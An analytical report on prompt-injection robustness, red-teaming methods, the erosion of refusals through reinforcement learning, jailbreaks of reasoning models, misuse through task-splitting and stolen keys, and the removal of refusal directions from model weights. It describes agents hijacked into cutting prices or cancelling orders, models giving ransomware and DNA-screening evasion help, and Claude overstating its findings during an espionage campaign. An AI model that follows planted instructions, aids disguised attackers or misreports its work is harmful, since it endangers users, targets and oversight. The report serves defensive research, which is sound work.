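OpenAI's tests rank its GPT-5.6 models in the opposite order from Gray Swan's benchmark. TechRepublic reports failure rates on OpenAI's indirect injections of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, which makes Luna the most robust. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeed against Luna more than twice as often as against Sol. The two tests count attempts differently, but that alone would not normally reverse the order. A developer who chose between these models using only OpenAI's test might well pick the one easiest for human attackers to hijack.

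There are fewer figures for Gemini, and Anthropic's result for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the smaller benchmark isn't directly comparable with the others. In mid-2026, VentureBeat found no injection results from Google for its Gemini 3 models. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a table of results from a different test in May 2026, lists success rates of 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 27.2% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. The three companies therefore rank in a fairly consistent order across tests, although the rates vary.

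### What training adds to a browser agent

Anthropic's browser test measures the model's own resistance separately from the effect of its safeguards. Professional red-teamers wrote attacks for 129 web environments, and each attack was tried ten times. Anthropic ran its models alone and then with "auto mode", which combines probes on incoming content with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

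| Model, with thinking | Environments where an attack worked, model alone | With auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* credits the new model for the lack of successful attacks in 129 environments. But auto mode also cut the number of environments where attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 from 81 to one, so most of the credit belongs to the safeguards. The Opus 5 result is also statistically compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%.

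The results for the models alone are better evidence about training. Opus 5 resisted attacks much better than Opus 4.8, but attacks succeeded against Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, about eight times as often as against the smaller Sonnet 5. General ability apparently doesn't produce this robustness by itself. Dziemian and colleagues likewise found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between ability and resistance.

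Resistance to planted instructions can also extend to messages left by other agents. OpenAI gave its models a browsing task with no internet access and a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time. GPT-6 Astra interacted with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions, although OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour.

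### An attack rehearsed in simulation

OpenAI tested whether its attacker, GPT-Red, could hijack a live agent without practising on it. Andon Labs had built the agent to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and access to a close simulation, where it could send attacks and see which tools the agent used in response. After revising its attacks there, GPT-Red used them on the live agent and achieved all three of its goals. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth more than $100 and offered it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

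OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards are being tested. The test involved one agent and one highly trained attacker with an unusually good simulation, so its success is weak evidence of how often such attacks would work elsewhere. It does show that limiting attempts on the live system may not help much if the attacker can rehearse on a copy. Many companies build agents from the same few models and widely available software, so an outsider could often make a rough copy.

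The vending machine also had a minimum price of 50 cents, and none of GPT-Red's goals required a lower price. If ordinary code had tied each item's minimum price to its cost, the first two goals would have been impossible, however persuasive the attack.

### When more attacks teach less

OpenAI expects robustness to keep improving as it uses more computation to generate more attacks. In November 2026, Zorz reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* on an experiment from the study *PIPETTE*, in which training on more attacks produced agents that were easier to hijack.

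The Waterloo group ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on the same 560 practice tasks. Both tools use reinforcement learning to train a model to write injections. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith found a working attack for 68.75% of the tasks and RL-Hammer for 33.39%. The group then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on the attacks each tool found, and tested each copy on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using three kinds of attack that were in neither training set. The table shows the result for whichever of these three kinds of attack worked best. It also includes PIPETTE, a tool the group built later.

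| Tool that supplied the attacks | Attacks collected | Tasks hijacked after reinforcement learning | Tasks hijacked after imitation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| PISmith | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| PIPETTE | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection was hijacked in 19 of the 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. PISmith's collection also gave the worse result in both experiments on a second model, Llama-8B, but only by one task in one experiment and two in the other. The evidence that a larger collection can do harm therefore rests mostly on a single comparison. As Zorz notes, the group chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B. The copy trained on the larger collection was therefore easier to hijack than the one trained on fewer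 attacks, but probably not easier than an agent with no training.

The group says this happens because the tools keep finding the same attack. Each tool earns a reward whenever an injection works, so once it finds a successful technique, it can keep earning rewards by reusing it on other tasks. Both tools also encourage variety, but they measure it by wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that the tool could satisfy this measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of such variants may learn to resist that one technique very well but gain almost no resistance to others.

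A simple calculation shows how little a large collection may contain. If a tool uses technique i with probability pᵢ, the expected number of different techniques among n attacks is

Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Suppose a tool that generates attacks uses one technique 99.9% of the time and splits the rest equally among 100 others. A collection of 7,000 attacks will contain about eight of the 101 techniques, and doubling the collection to 14,000 will raise that only to about 14. A tool that used all the techniques equally would cover almost all of them with 700 attacks.

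To test the explanation, the group had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent. A statistical method reduced these descriptions to a small set of recurring techniques. A grader then scored, from 0 to 1, how fully the set explained attacks from outside the collection. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving early. The PIPETTE tool adds a reward for new techniques,

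r = S · (1 − E)

where S is 1 if the attack works and E is the score for how well known techniques explain it. Repeating a known technique earns almost nothing extra, and neither does a novel attack that fails. With this reward, the score rose to about 0.6.

PIPETTE's collection was the largest of the three and produced the most robust agents, so a large collection isn't harmful in itself. Additional attacks seem to help when they introduce new techniques. But variety may not account for the whole difference, because the tools also sampled attacks differently and the models were far smaller than the leading ones.

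The result is a stronger objection to collecting attacks on a fixed model than to self-play. RL-Hammer and PISmith attacked a model that never learned from its failures, so the same trick kept earning a reward. In self-play, the defender learns to resist the trick and the attacker has to find a new one. *PISmith* (2026) recommends developing its tool toward self-play and cites GPT-Red as support. But OpenAI used the finished GPT-Red to write the injections for GPT-5.6, so the benefit depended on how much variety the attacker had retained from self-play. A developer who reports only the number of training attacks or the amount of computation leaves out how varied the attacks were, which matters most here.

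In the table, imitation training, in which the model learns to act as it would have without the injection, produced more robust agents than reinforcement learning from every collection, but it also made them less useful. Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of ordinary tasks before training. After training on PISmith's attacks, it completed 60.8% with reinforcement learning and 53.6% with imitation. Llama-8B fell from 40.2% to about 16% with imitation. Some of the extra safety therefore probably came from agents that gave up more easily.

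### Limiting what the agent can do

The rival approach assumes that the model will sometimes follow planted instructions and tries to limit the damage. CaMeL, one system of this type, divides the work between two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a plan, similar to a computer program, that specifies which tools to use. The second reads the emails or web pages and extracts the information the plan needs, but has no tools. If the plan is fixed in advance, a stranger's email can't add a step to it.

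Other designs track where information came from. Microsoft's FIDES, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, controls the flow of information to block indirect injections deterministically. A system of this kind might let an agent read untrusted web pages or send private files, but not send private files after reading untrusted pages.

These limits make agents less useful, because agents often have to decide what to do next from what they have just read. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug can't plan every step before it has seen the code. *PIPETTE* compares CaMeL with adversarial training on Qwen3-4B, using fixed attacks written in advance.

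| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 61.9% | 44.5% |
| CaMeL | 1.7% | 57.7% | 37.1% |
| PIPETTE training | 0.5% | 65.0% | 57.9% |

On these figures, training is both safer and more useful. However, the group was comparing its own method with a rival, on a small model that may be poor at writing plans. It also didn't test CaMeL against attackers who revise their injections, and those attackers hijacked PIPETTE-trained agents in up to 10% of tasks. Limits enforced by software should weaken less against such attackers, since rewording an email doesn't give the attacker access to a tool.

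Design limits don't stop every attack either. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, the plan has to include a payment, and a forged invoice could supply the wrong account number without containing any instruction. Stopping that requires a further check, such as a list of approved accounts or confirmation by the user.

How much an agent has to rely on training depends on its job. If an agent copies figures from invoices into a spreadsheet, its developer can fix the steps in advance, and a hijacked model can then do little worse than enter a wrong number. A coding agent that reads unfamiliar documentation and runs commands based on it needs much more freedom, so its developer has to rely more on training the model to ignore planted instructions.

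## Do refusals survive later training for reasoning and long tasks?

A coding agent that runs unfamiliar commands depends heavily on its safety training, but developers often train it further afterward. They also use reinforcement learning to make models better at mathematics, programming, research and other long tasks, usually with a reward that depends only on the result. If the reward depends on a program passing its tests, a model that declines to write the program gets no reward, whatever its reason. Some researchers therefore expect this kind of training to make models refuse less often. Experiments have found large drops in refusals in some settings and almost no drop in others.

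### How a task reward could weaken refusal

Task training rarely includes harmful requests, so it rarely penalises a refusal directly. But it can strengthen habits that get in the way of refusing. Suppose a model has several ways r of handling a request x, and way r succeeds with probability g(r). By the exact solution to the training objective, the optimal policy chooses way r with probability

p*(r | x) = p_ref(r | x) · exp(g(r) / β) / Z(x)

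Suppose a search agent softens its query on a sensitive subject 90% of the time and searches for the user's exact words 10% of the time. Softened queries lead to the right answer 40% of the time and exact ones 60%. With β at 0.1, training raises the share of exact queries from 10% to 45%. The reward favours exact wording, not harm, but softening was part of what kept the agent safe. If both kinds of query had succeeded equally often, training would have left their shares unchanged.

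Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, turn this into a theorem. Let s(r) be the probability that way r is safe, and let w(r) = exp(g(r)/β). The model's expected safety on request x then changes by at most

|Cov(s, w)| / E[w]

where the covariance and the average are those of the model before training. If safety and success are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change at all. For other cases they prove a looser limit based on how far the policy has moved. In the example of the search agent that limit comes to 1.17, which is no help, because safety is a probability and can't change by more than 1.

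Independence is plausible for school mathematics and much less so for web search. The theorem also treats each request separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so an update on a harmless question can change its response to a harmful one. To a first approximation, a training step of size η that improves the task score J_task changes the safety score J_safe by

η · (∇J_task · ∇J_safe)

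where each gradient ∇ lists how a score responds to small changes in the parameters. If the product is negative, the model becomes less safe as it gets better at the task. Researchers have to find out by experiment which tasks have this effect.

### Search agents under a simple attack

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (Yang, Padarha and colleagues, 2025) studies four open-weight models that already refused harmful requests: Qwen 2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. The researchers trained the models to answer factual questions with a search engine. The reward depended on whether the final answer matched the reference and whether the model followed the required format. The researchers then tested the models on 871 harmful requests. A judge model scored how strongly each model refused, how safe its whole answer was,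 and how safe each search query was.

Without an attack, the refusal scores before and after training differed by less than one point out of 100. When asked how to launder money, the trained Qwen model searched for the legal consequences of money laundering. But when the trained Llama model searched the web, it still sent harmful queries in 57.1% of cases.

The researchers then used a simple attack that made the models search before they had a chance to refuse. It lowered the trained models' refusal scores by up to 23.8%, the safety of their answers by up to 31.8% and the safety of their search queries by up to 69.6%. The attack affected the original models less. In the money-laundering case, the original Qwen model made one safe search and stopped, while the trained one sent three harmful queries, each about a different step of the crime. Yang and colleagues explain that the reward had favoured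 queries that closely match the question, so the trained models also wrote closely matching queries for harmful requests. Over 200 training steps, accuracy on ordinary questions rose while search safety under attack fell.

A test that counted only refusals would have missed most of this damage. The researchers found a direction in the models' activations that controlled how safe the queries were. In Qwen, this direction was almost unrelated to the one that controls refusal. Strengthening the refusal direction changed the wording of the refusal but not the queries.

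They could also repair most of the damage during training, by changing the reward to

r = r_task − λ · max(0, h · d)

Here h is the internal state of a frozen copy of the original model at the start of a query, d is the harmful direction, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With this reward, training only on harmless questions brought search safety back to the original models' level, left accuracy almost unchanged, and used 0.3% more computation. When the researchers trained only on harmful requests, with the penalty but no task reward, the model stopped searching or sent a meaningless placeholder. They did not test the repair against attackers who target the penalty. They also tested only one tool and one-sentence requests, and trained each configuration once.

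Another remedy is to reward safety directly. *SafeSearch* (2025) rewards the final answer for being safe and useful, and adds a separate reward for safe queries. *COMPASS* (2026) argues that an agent's other actions can also be risky, and that a reward for queries doesn't identify which of those actions went wrong.

### Reasoning models that comply more readily

DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from early 2025, raised similar concerns about training for reasoning. In the talk *Jailbreaking Aligned LLMs, Reasoning Models & Agents*, the computer scientist Siva Reddy describes his group asking R1 for help with ransomware, without any jailbreak. R1 wrote in its reasoning that this was a serious crime, but that it would give the steps with a warning because the user wanted them. On chemical and biological requests, it gave more unsafe answers than any other model in the comparison,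 including DeepSeek-V3 and Google's Gemma. It was also good at writing jailbreaks that worked on other models.

Reddy says that V3 and Gemma had received preference training, while R1 "just goes through the RL training". DeepSeek's technical report describes a final stage of R1's training that also rewarded harmlessness, so the contrast is less clear than he suggests. Comparing different finished models also can't show that task rewards removed refusals R1 once had. In a related result, Reddy's group could easily find universal jailbreaks for models trained only by imitation, but rarely for preference-trained models. He notes that the preference-trained models had also gone through extensive red-teaming, which might explain the difference.

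*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) makes a closer comparison, between Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images, and R1-Onevision, a version of it with added reasoning training. A set of image-based jailbreaks succeeded 19.13% of the time against Qwen2.5-VL and 69.07% of the time against R1-Onevision.

The researchers then cut R1-Onevision's attack success rate to 5.65%, below the original model's, without any retraining. A separate safety model scored each step of R1-Onevision's reasoning, and the system inserted a short reminder to think safely whenever a step scored too low. Intervening only in the first one to three steps was usually enough. With the reminder, the researchers needed to sample as few as two possible next steps to find one that met the safety threshold, whereas without it even the safest of 20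 could fall short. The model could therefore still respond safely but almost never did under attack. This resembles the shallow refusals that Qi and colleagues found, where the first few words largely determined the rest. The remedy works only if the developer controls how the model runs, because someone who downloads the weights can leave out the safety model.

### Two studies in which safety persisted

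Cho and colleagues tested their theorem on six versions of Qwen 2.5 trained with reinforcement learning for mathematics or programming, five with 7 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. Using about 1,400 harmful instructions from five collections, they found that the training preserved or improved safety. But three of the six started from models without instruction training, which presumably had few refusals to lose. The tests also used plain chat instructions, with no tools and no attacker who adapts. Yang and colleagues' search agents likewise refused plain requests about as strongly as before their training, and most of the damage appeared only under attack, so the two studies conflict less than their titles suggest.

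*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studied agents on ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't say what the new dose should be. A safe agent checks or asks before it changes anything. A judge model scores safety and helpfulness separately, each from 0 to 3.

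Plaut had expected the models to start out safe and lose that safety when trained to be helpful. Instead, all 19 open-weight models he tried were unsafe from the start, usually acting at the first opportunity. He therefore trained four of them for safety himself, using direct preference optimisation, and then trained them for helpfulness. To measure how much safety survived, he calculated

(safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

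A result of 0% means that the second stage removed all of the gain, and 100% means that the second stage had no effect on it. A lower β lets the model move further from its starting point.

| Model | Safety gain kept, β = 0.05 | Safety gain kept, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 89% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 79% | 64% |
| Phi 4 (14B) | 76% | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88% | 105% |
| Average | 84% | 84% |

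When safety training came after helpfulness training, only 11% and 4% of the gain in helpfulness remained on average. Across all the training runs, Plaut found a linear trade-off between safety and helpfulness (R² = 0.77). Training for both at once produced another point on the same line. Yet his training data included agent runs that were both safe and helpful, often because the agent had gathered information before acting.

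Safety may have persisted partly because Plaut trained only on pairs of runs whose scores differed by at least two points. Plaut says an agent that notices missing information and offers the user options typically scores 2 for helpfulness, while one that goes ahead unsafely scores 3. Because that gap is only one point, the helpfulness training would seldom have taught the model that asking was worse than acting. A model rewarded only for finishing tasks would learn to act instead of asking.

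Plaut also hasn't ruled out that his helpfulness training was ineffective, though he doubts it. He used one benchmark and small models, and didn't test them against attackers. His result is good evidence that a second round of training doesn't necessarily erase careful behavior, but it doesn't show that refusals survive reinforcement learning that rewards completing tasks.

### The missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra

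A frontier model can lose almost all of its refusals on a dangerous task from one release to the next. SecureBio found this in GPT-6.2 Astra after getting early access on October 26, 2026, about three weeks before the public release. In one test, SecureBio asks an agent to get around the checks that companies run on synthetic DNA orders to stop customers from obtaining dangerous sequences. With the biological classifiers switched off, the first variant refused 2.1% of these requests. Earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused all of them under the same conditions.

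Without biological safeguards, the two generations did about equally well on the task (69.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 72.8% for GPT-6 Astra), so the main change was in how readily the model agreed to help. A high score on this test doesn't necessarily mean that a criminal could use the results. In the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the same group, SecureBio, judged that the method an earlier model had found would be inconvenient to carry out in practice.

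The model also didn't always give full help in the cases outside the 2.1%. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then continued to help with the evasion. SecureBio accepts that this can reduce the direct risk, but warns that a user might apply the same help to a dangerous sequence. This resembles a safe completion, so OpenAI's shift away from plain refusals may have contributed to the result, though SecureBio doesn't suggest this.

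A week after SecureBio reported its first findings, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request with the classifiers off. The production safeguards had blocked all such requests, so there is no sign that the public was exposed. SecureBio still considers the model's own refusals important, because an attacker may get past the classifiers and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted customers.

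The variants shared one set of weights, so the repair may not have involved any retraining. OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra so that its refusal boundary could be made more conservative for users OpenAI considers high risk. If GPT-6.2 has the same ability, changing a setting could have been enough. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said it "adjusted" the refusal boundaries of both GPT-6.2 models, which fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

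SecureBio does not explain the original loss of refusals. Reinforcement learning on long tasks may have caused it, but OpenAI could also have left out some safety training, chosen the wrong setting or decided to rely on the classifiers. Measuring refusal rates at successive points in training would help distinguish these explanations, as it did for the search agents.

The episode is much better evidence about testing. According to OpenAI's overview, the GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, so a developer who looked only at general results could have missed the regression. OpenAI also retests its models on jailbreaks from earlier rounds, but a model can pass those tests and still comply with a direct request that its predecessor refused. A developer therefore also has to repeat the direct requests, with the outer safeguards switched off.

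Refusal rates can also change without retraining. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of hazardous biology questions rose by almost 30% within three months because Google had added refusals at the API level. The model answered harmless questions as often as before. An outside tester who saw only the higher score might easily have attributed it to better training.

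### Whether more reasoning adds robustness

Even if training for reasoning can weaken refusals, the reasoning itself may help a model resist attacks. In January 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* by letting o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer, without adversarial training for the tasks in the study. Attacks of many kinds succeeded less often as the models reasoned more, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. There were important exceptions, and the researchers also found new attacks aimed at the reasoning.

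Six months later, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar benefit in smaller open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, but only when attackers could not see the reasoning. When they could, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. This may be because each extra step is another chance to produce something harmful. If each step has a 0.1% chance of containing something harmful, the chance that at least one step does is 9.5% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. A safe final answer doesn't help if the attacker has already read the harmful step. Agents have a similar problem even when their reasoning is hidden, because they act between stretches of reasoning.

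*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when an attack's components resemble the model's training data. A model has to interpret an attacked input well enough to apply its safety rules, and adversarial training gives it that ability. In the experiments, models that were already fairly robust gained the most from extra reasoning. On this account, longer reasoning can't replace safety training, but each makes the other more useful.

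In later tests of leading models, more reasoning also did not always improve safety. In Anthropic's computer-use tests, single prompt injections succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 more than twice as often when it reasoned at length. GPT-5.1's reasoning did little to protect it from attacks that imitate a chain of thought.

### Rewarding safe reasoning and recovery

Deliberative alignment gave models written rules to reason about, and newer methods also reward models for using that reasoning well. On harmful requests, *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separately scores whether the reasoning assesses the danger, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer offers something useful. It combines training on these rewards with mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, so the model is still rewarded for safety while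 it learns to solve problems.

When a safety update would reduce reasoning ability, the method removes the part of the update that conflicts. If g_s and g_r are the gradients for safety and reasoning, and their product is negative, it replaces g_s with

g_s − (g_s · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) · g_r

To a first approximation, the adjusted update no longer harms reasoning. Sun and colleagues report that models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters became safer and refused fewer harmless requests, while keeping their general reasoning ability. But this correction protects reasoning from safety training, and the search agents needed their safety protected from task training. To do that, a developer would have to remove the part of a task update that reduces safety.

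Rewarding a model for assessing danger in its reasoning could also teach it to write convincing assessments that have little effect on its decisions. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from its grader in deliberative alignment because of this risk. The reward for agreement between reasoning and answer should help, but only to the extent that the grader can tell whether the assessment affected the answer.

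Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, train models to recover after their reasoning has already become unsafe. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model little practice at this, because a model that usually refuses at once rarely produces a bad beginning. Other methods supply bad beginnings written in advance, but these may differ from the mistakes the model makes itself. Self-ReSET collects the model's own mistakes as it trains:

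1. The model reasons about a request while a separate guard model labels the text as safe or unsafe, token by token.
2. If the guard finds two unsafe tokens in a row, the system cuts the reasoning off at the first unsafe token and stores what came before, up to and including that token.
3. The model later resumes from the stored text several times, and each attempt earns a reward if the final answer is safe.
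4. New mistakes replace the oldest ones in storage, so the examples keep up with the model as it changes.

The model earns a reward on harmless requests only if it helps, which discourages over-refusal. The algorithm learns only when some attempts from the same starting point succeed and others fail. Cutting off the reasoning before the model has fully committed to a harmful plan makes it more likely that some attempts will recover.

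Zhang and colleagues trained three open-weight reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless requests. They report that the models became more robust, especially to unfamiliar jailbreaks, and kept their mathematical ability. The method collects only mistakes that the guard detects, so attacks that get past the guard may be missing from the training. The tests also covered only text. An agent has to recover before it makes a harmful tool call, so the training would also need to restart the model from points just before such calls.

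## Attacks that a refusal policy cannot recognise, and attacks that remove it

A model can recover from unsafe reasoning only if something about the task looks unsafe. An attacker who divides a harmful project into ordinary tasks, or lies convincingly about its purpose, may never send a request that the model should refuse. Someone who can alter the model's weights can remove its refusals, and someone who corrupts its training data may be able to switch them off with a secret phrase. A model could score perfectly on every jailbreak test and still be vulnerable to all of these attacks.

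### Harm assembled from harmless parts

Many harmful tasks have a difficult part that is harmless and an easy part that is harmful. A frontier model can do the difficult part but refuses the harmful one, while a weaker open-weight model may attempt both but lacks the skill for the difficult part. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested how much an attacker gains by using both models.

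In one experiment, the attacker wanted working code with a deliberate security flaw but gave the frontier model only an ordinary programming exercise. For each of 300 combinations of exercise and flaw, GPT-4 judged whether the final code worked and had the flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest frontier model in the study, never succeeded when the researchers asked it directly for the flawed code.

| Weaker model | Success alone | Success combined with Claude 3 Opus |
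|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |

Dividing the task was not enough by itself. When one model did both parts, Llama 2 70B succeeded 3.3% of the time and Claude 3 Opus still never succeeded. The exercises were synthetic and a model graded the results, so the exact rates are uncertain, but grading errors are unlikely to explain a jump from 2% to 43%. Claude wrote nothing harmful, so to prevent the attack its developer would have had to train it to refuse requests from ordinary programmers.

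Jones and colleagues expected the problem to grow as both kinds of model improved, though the weaker model mattered more in their figures. Replacing Claude 3 Opus with Claude 3 Haiku, a much less capable model, lowered Llama 2 70B's success rate only from 42.7% to 39.0%, while replacing Llama 2 70B with the 13B version lowered it to 4.0%. Open-weight models have improved greatly since then. A year later, *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that asking one strong model a series of innocent-looking questions raised the rate of misuse modestly in cybersecurity and by more in biology.

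Monitoring across sessions may reveal the pattern if all the parts go to one developer, but no company sees a harmful part that runs on the attacker's own computer. Jones and colleagues recommend testing models in combination, and repeating the tests after release because any new model may make an older one more useful to attackers. Such tests measure the risk without reducing it. A developer can reduce it by restricting a whole subject, as Anthropic did with most biology questions when it launched Fable 5, but honest users then lose that help too.

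### Attackers who claim to be defenders

Security testers look for flaws in computer systems and write code to exploit them, with the owner's permission. Criminals do the same work without permission, so a request to test a network may read the same from either. If attackers and defenders are equally likely to write a given request, then by Bayes' rule the request is no evidence of which one sent it. A claim to be a security tester adds little, because attackers can make it just as easily. Longer reasoning doesn't help either, since the conversation doesn't contain the information needed to tell them apart.

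The claim is sometimes true. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. The payments, of $2,000 and $5,000, supposedly came from two companies that this person had also broken into and extorted.

An account's history contains more evidence than a single conversation. Suppose one user in 1,000 is an attacker, and a suspicious sign, such as an interest in many unrelated networks, is three times as common among attackers as among defenders. One such sign raises the chance that the user is an attacker from 0.1% to 0.3%, which is far too low to justify a refusal. Ten independent signs multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and raise the chance to 98%. Real signs overlap, so a developer would need more than ten to be that confident. Still, a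 history can justify closing an account even if no single message in it would justify a refusal.

### An espionage campaign run through a coding agent

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which the attackers used a false identity and split the work into separate tasks. In September 2025, Anthropic found that a group, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, was using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

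The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software divided the operation into technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic had trained Claude extensively to avoid harmful behaviour, yet Claude carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The operators chose the targets and approved the main escalations, such as moving from reconnaissance to breaking in.

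Anthropic detected the operation because the activity was so sustained. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at several per second, which few human testers could do. Anthropic spent ten days working out the full extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and warning the targets. By then the group had stolen data, so monitoring limited the damage but didn't prevent it. Claude also slowed the attackers by overstating its findings and sometimes reporting passwords that didn't work, but defenders can't count on more capable models to make such mistakes.

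The account comes only from Anthropic, which could see only what the group did with Claude. Still, Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate how easily the group deceived Claude, though it has some reason to emphasise its success in catching the group.

### How misuse spread in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It concludes that the methods of the 2025 campaign have spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, partly because anyone can now download software that organises agents in a similar way. In one case, a group of Chinese-speaking operators that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations. A lead agent divided the work among many other agents, which ran in parallel. In another case, a single French-speaking activist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and other organisations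 and broke into at least 14 of them.

Refusal still stopped some of the worst requests. A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. When Claude pointed out the political bias in a system for scoring the operation's staff, the propagandist gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scores. Refusal can therefore block the most openly harmful part of a project while the attacker continues the rest under milder descriptions.

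Only one of the cases involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, and in that case someone was illicitly copying the model's abilities. Anthropic credits the safeguards around these models for the absence of cyberattack cases. This may well be right, but Fable 5 was available for less than three of the nine months, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

Among 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, skill at organising agents distinguished the most dangerous users better than technical skill did. The company has since updated its classifiers and probes to detect signs of this behaviour. A policy applied to one conversation at a time is poorly suited to detecting it, because the organisation is visible in how requests relate to one another.

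Attackers can get around account histories too. Customers' software identifies itself to a model with an API key, a kind of password, and criminals now steal these keys to use and sell. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing the traffic with that of the rightful owners. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The history attached to a stolen key is mostly a record of an innocent company's activity. In the earlier example, an attacker who spreads ten suspicious signs evenly over ten accounts leaves each account looking 99.7% likely to be honest.

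Verified access helps most with dual-use work, but only if customers protect their keys and accounts. Developers also need information from outside the company. Anthropic found the operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside investigators, and it shares what it learns with authorities and other companies. Its latest models have stronger safeguards against biology research that could also help someone make a weapon, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO.

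### Refusal inside the model

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change the model itself, as well as the text it reads. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction, meaning a particular pattern across the numbers in the model's activations, that largely controlled refusal. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests and kept nearly all their other abilities. When they strengthened it, the models refused harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

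Seven of the 13 models had been trained with preference optimisation, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, and six had learned to refuse through fine-tuning alone. Both groups had the same weakness. On a standard test, removing the direction raised Qwen 7B's rate of harmful answers from 7.0% to 79.2%. Llama 2 70B's rate reached 62.9% without its developer's default safety instructions, but only 4.4% with them. Whoever runs the model decides whether to include those instructions.

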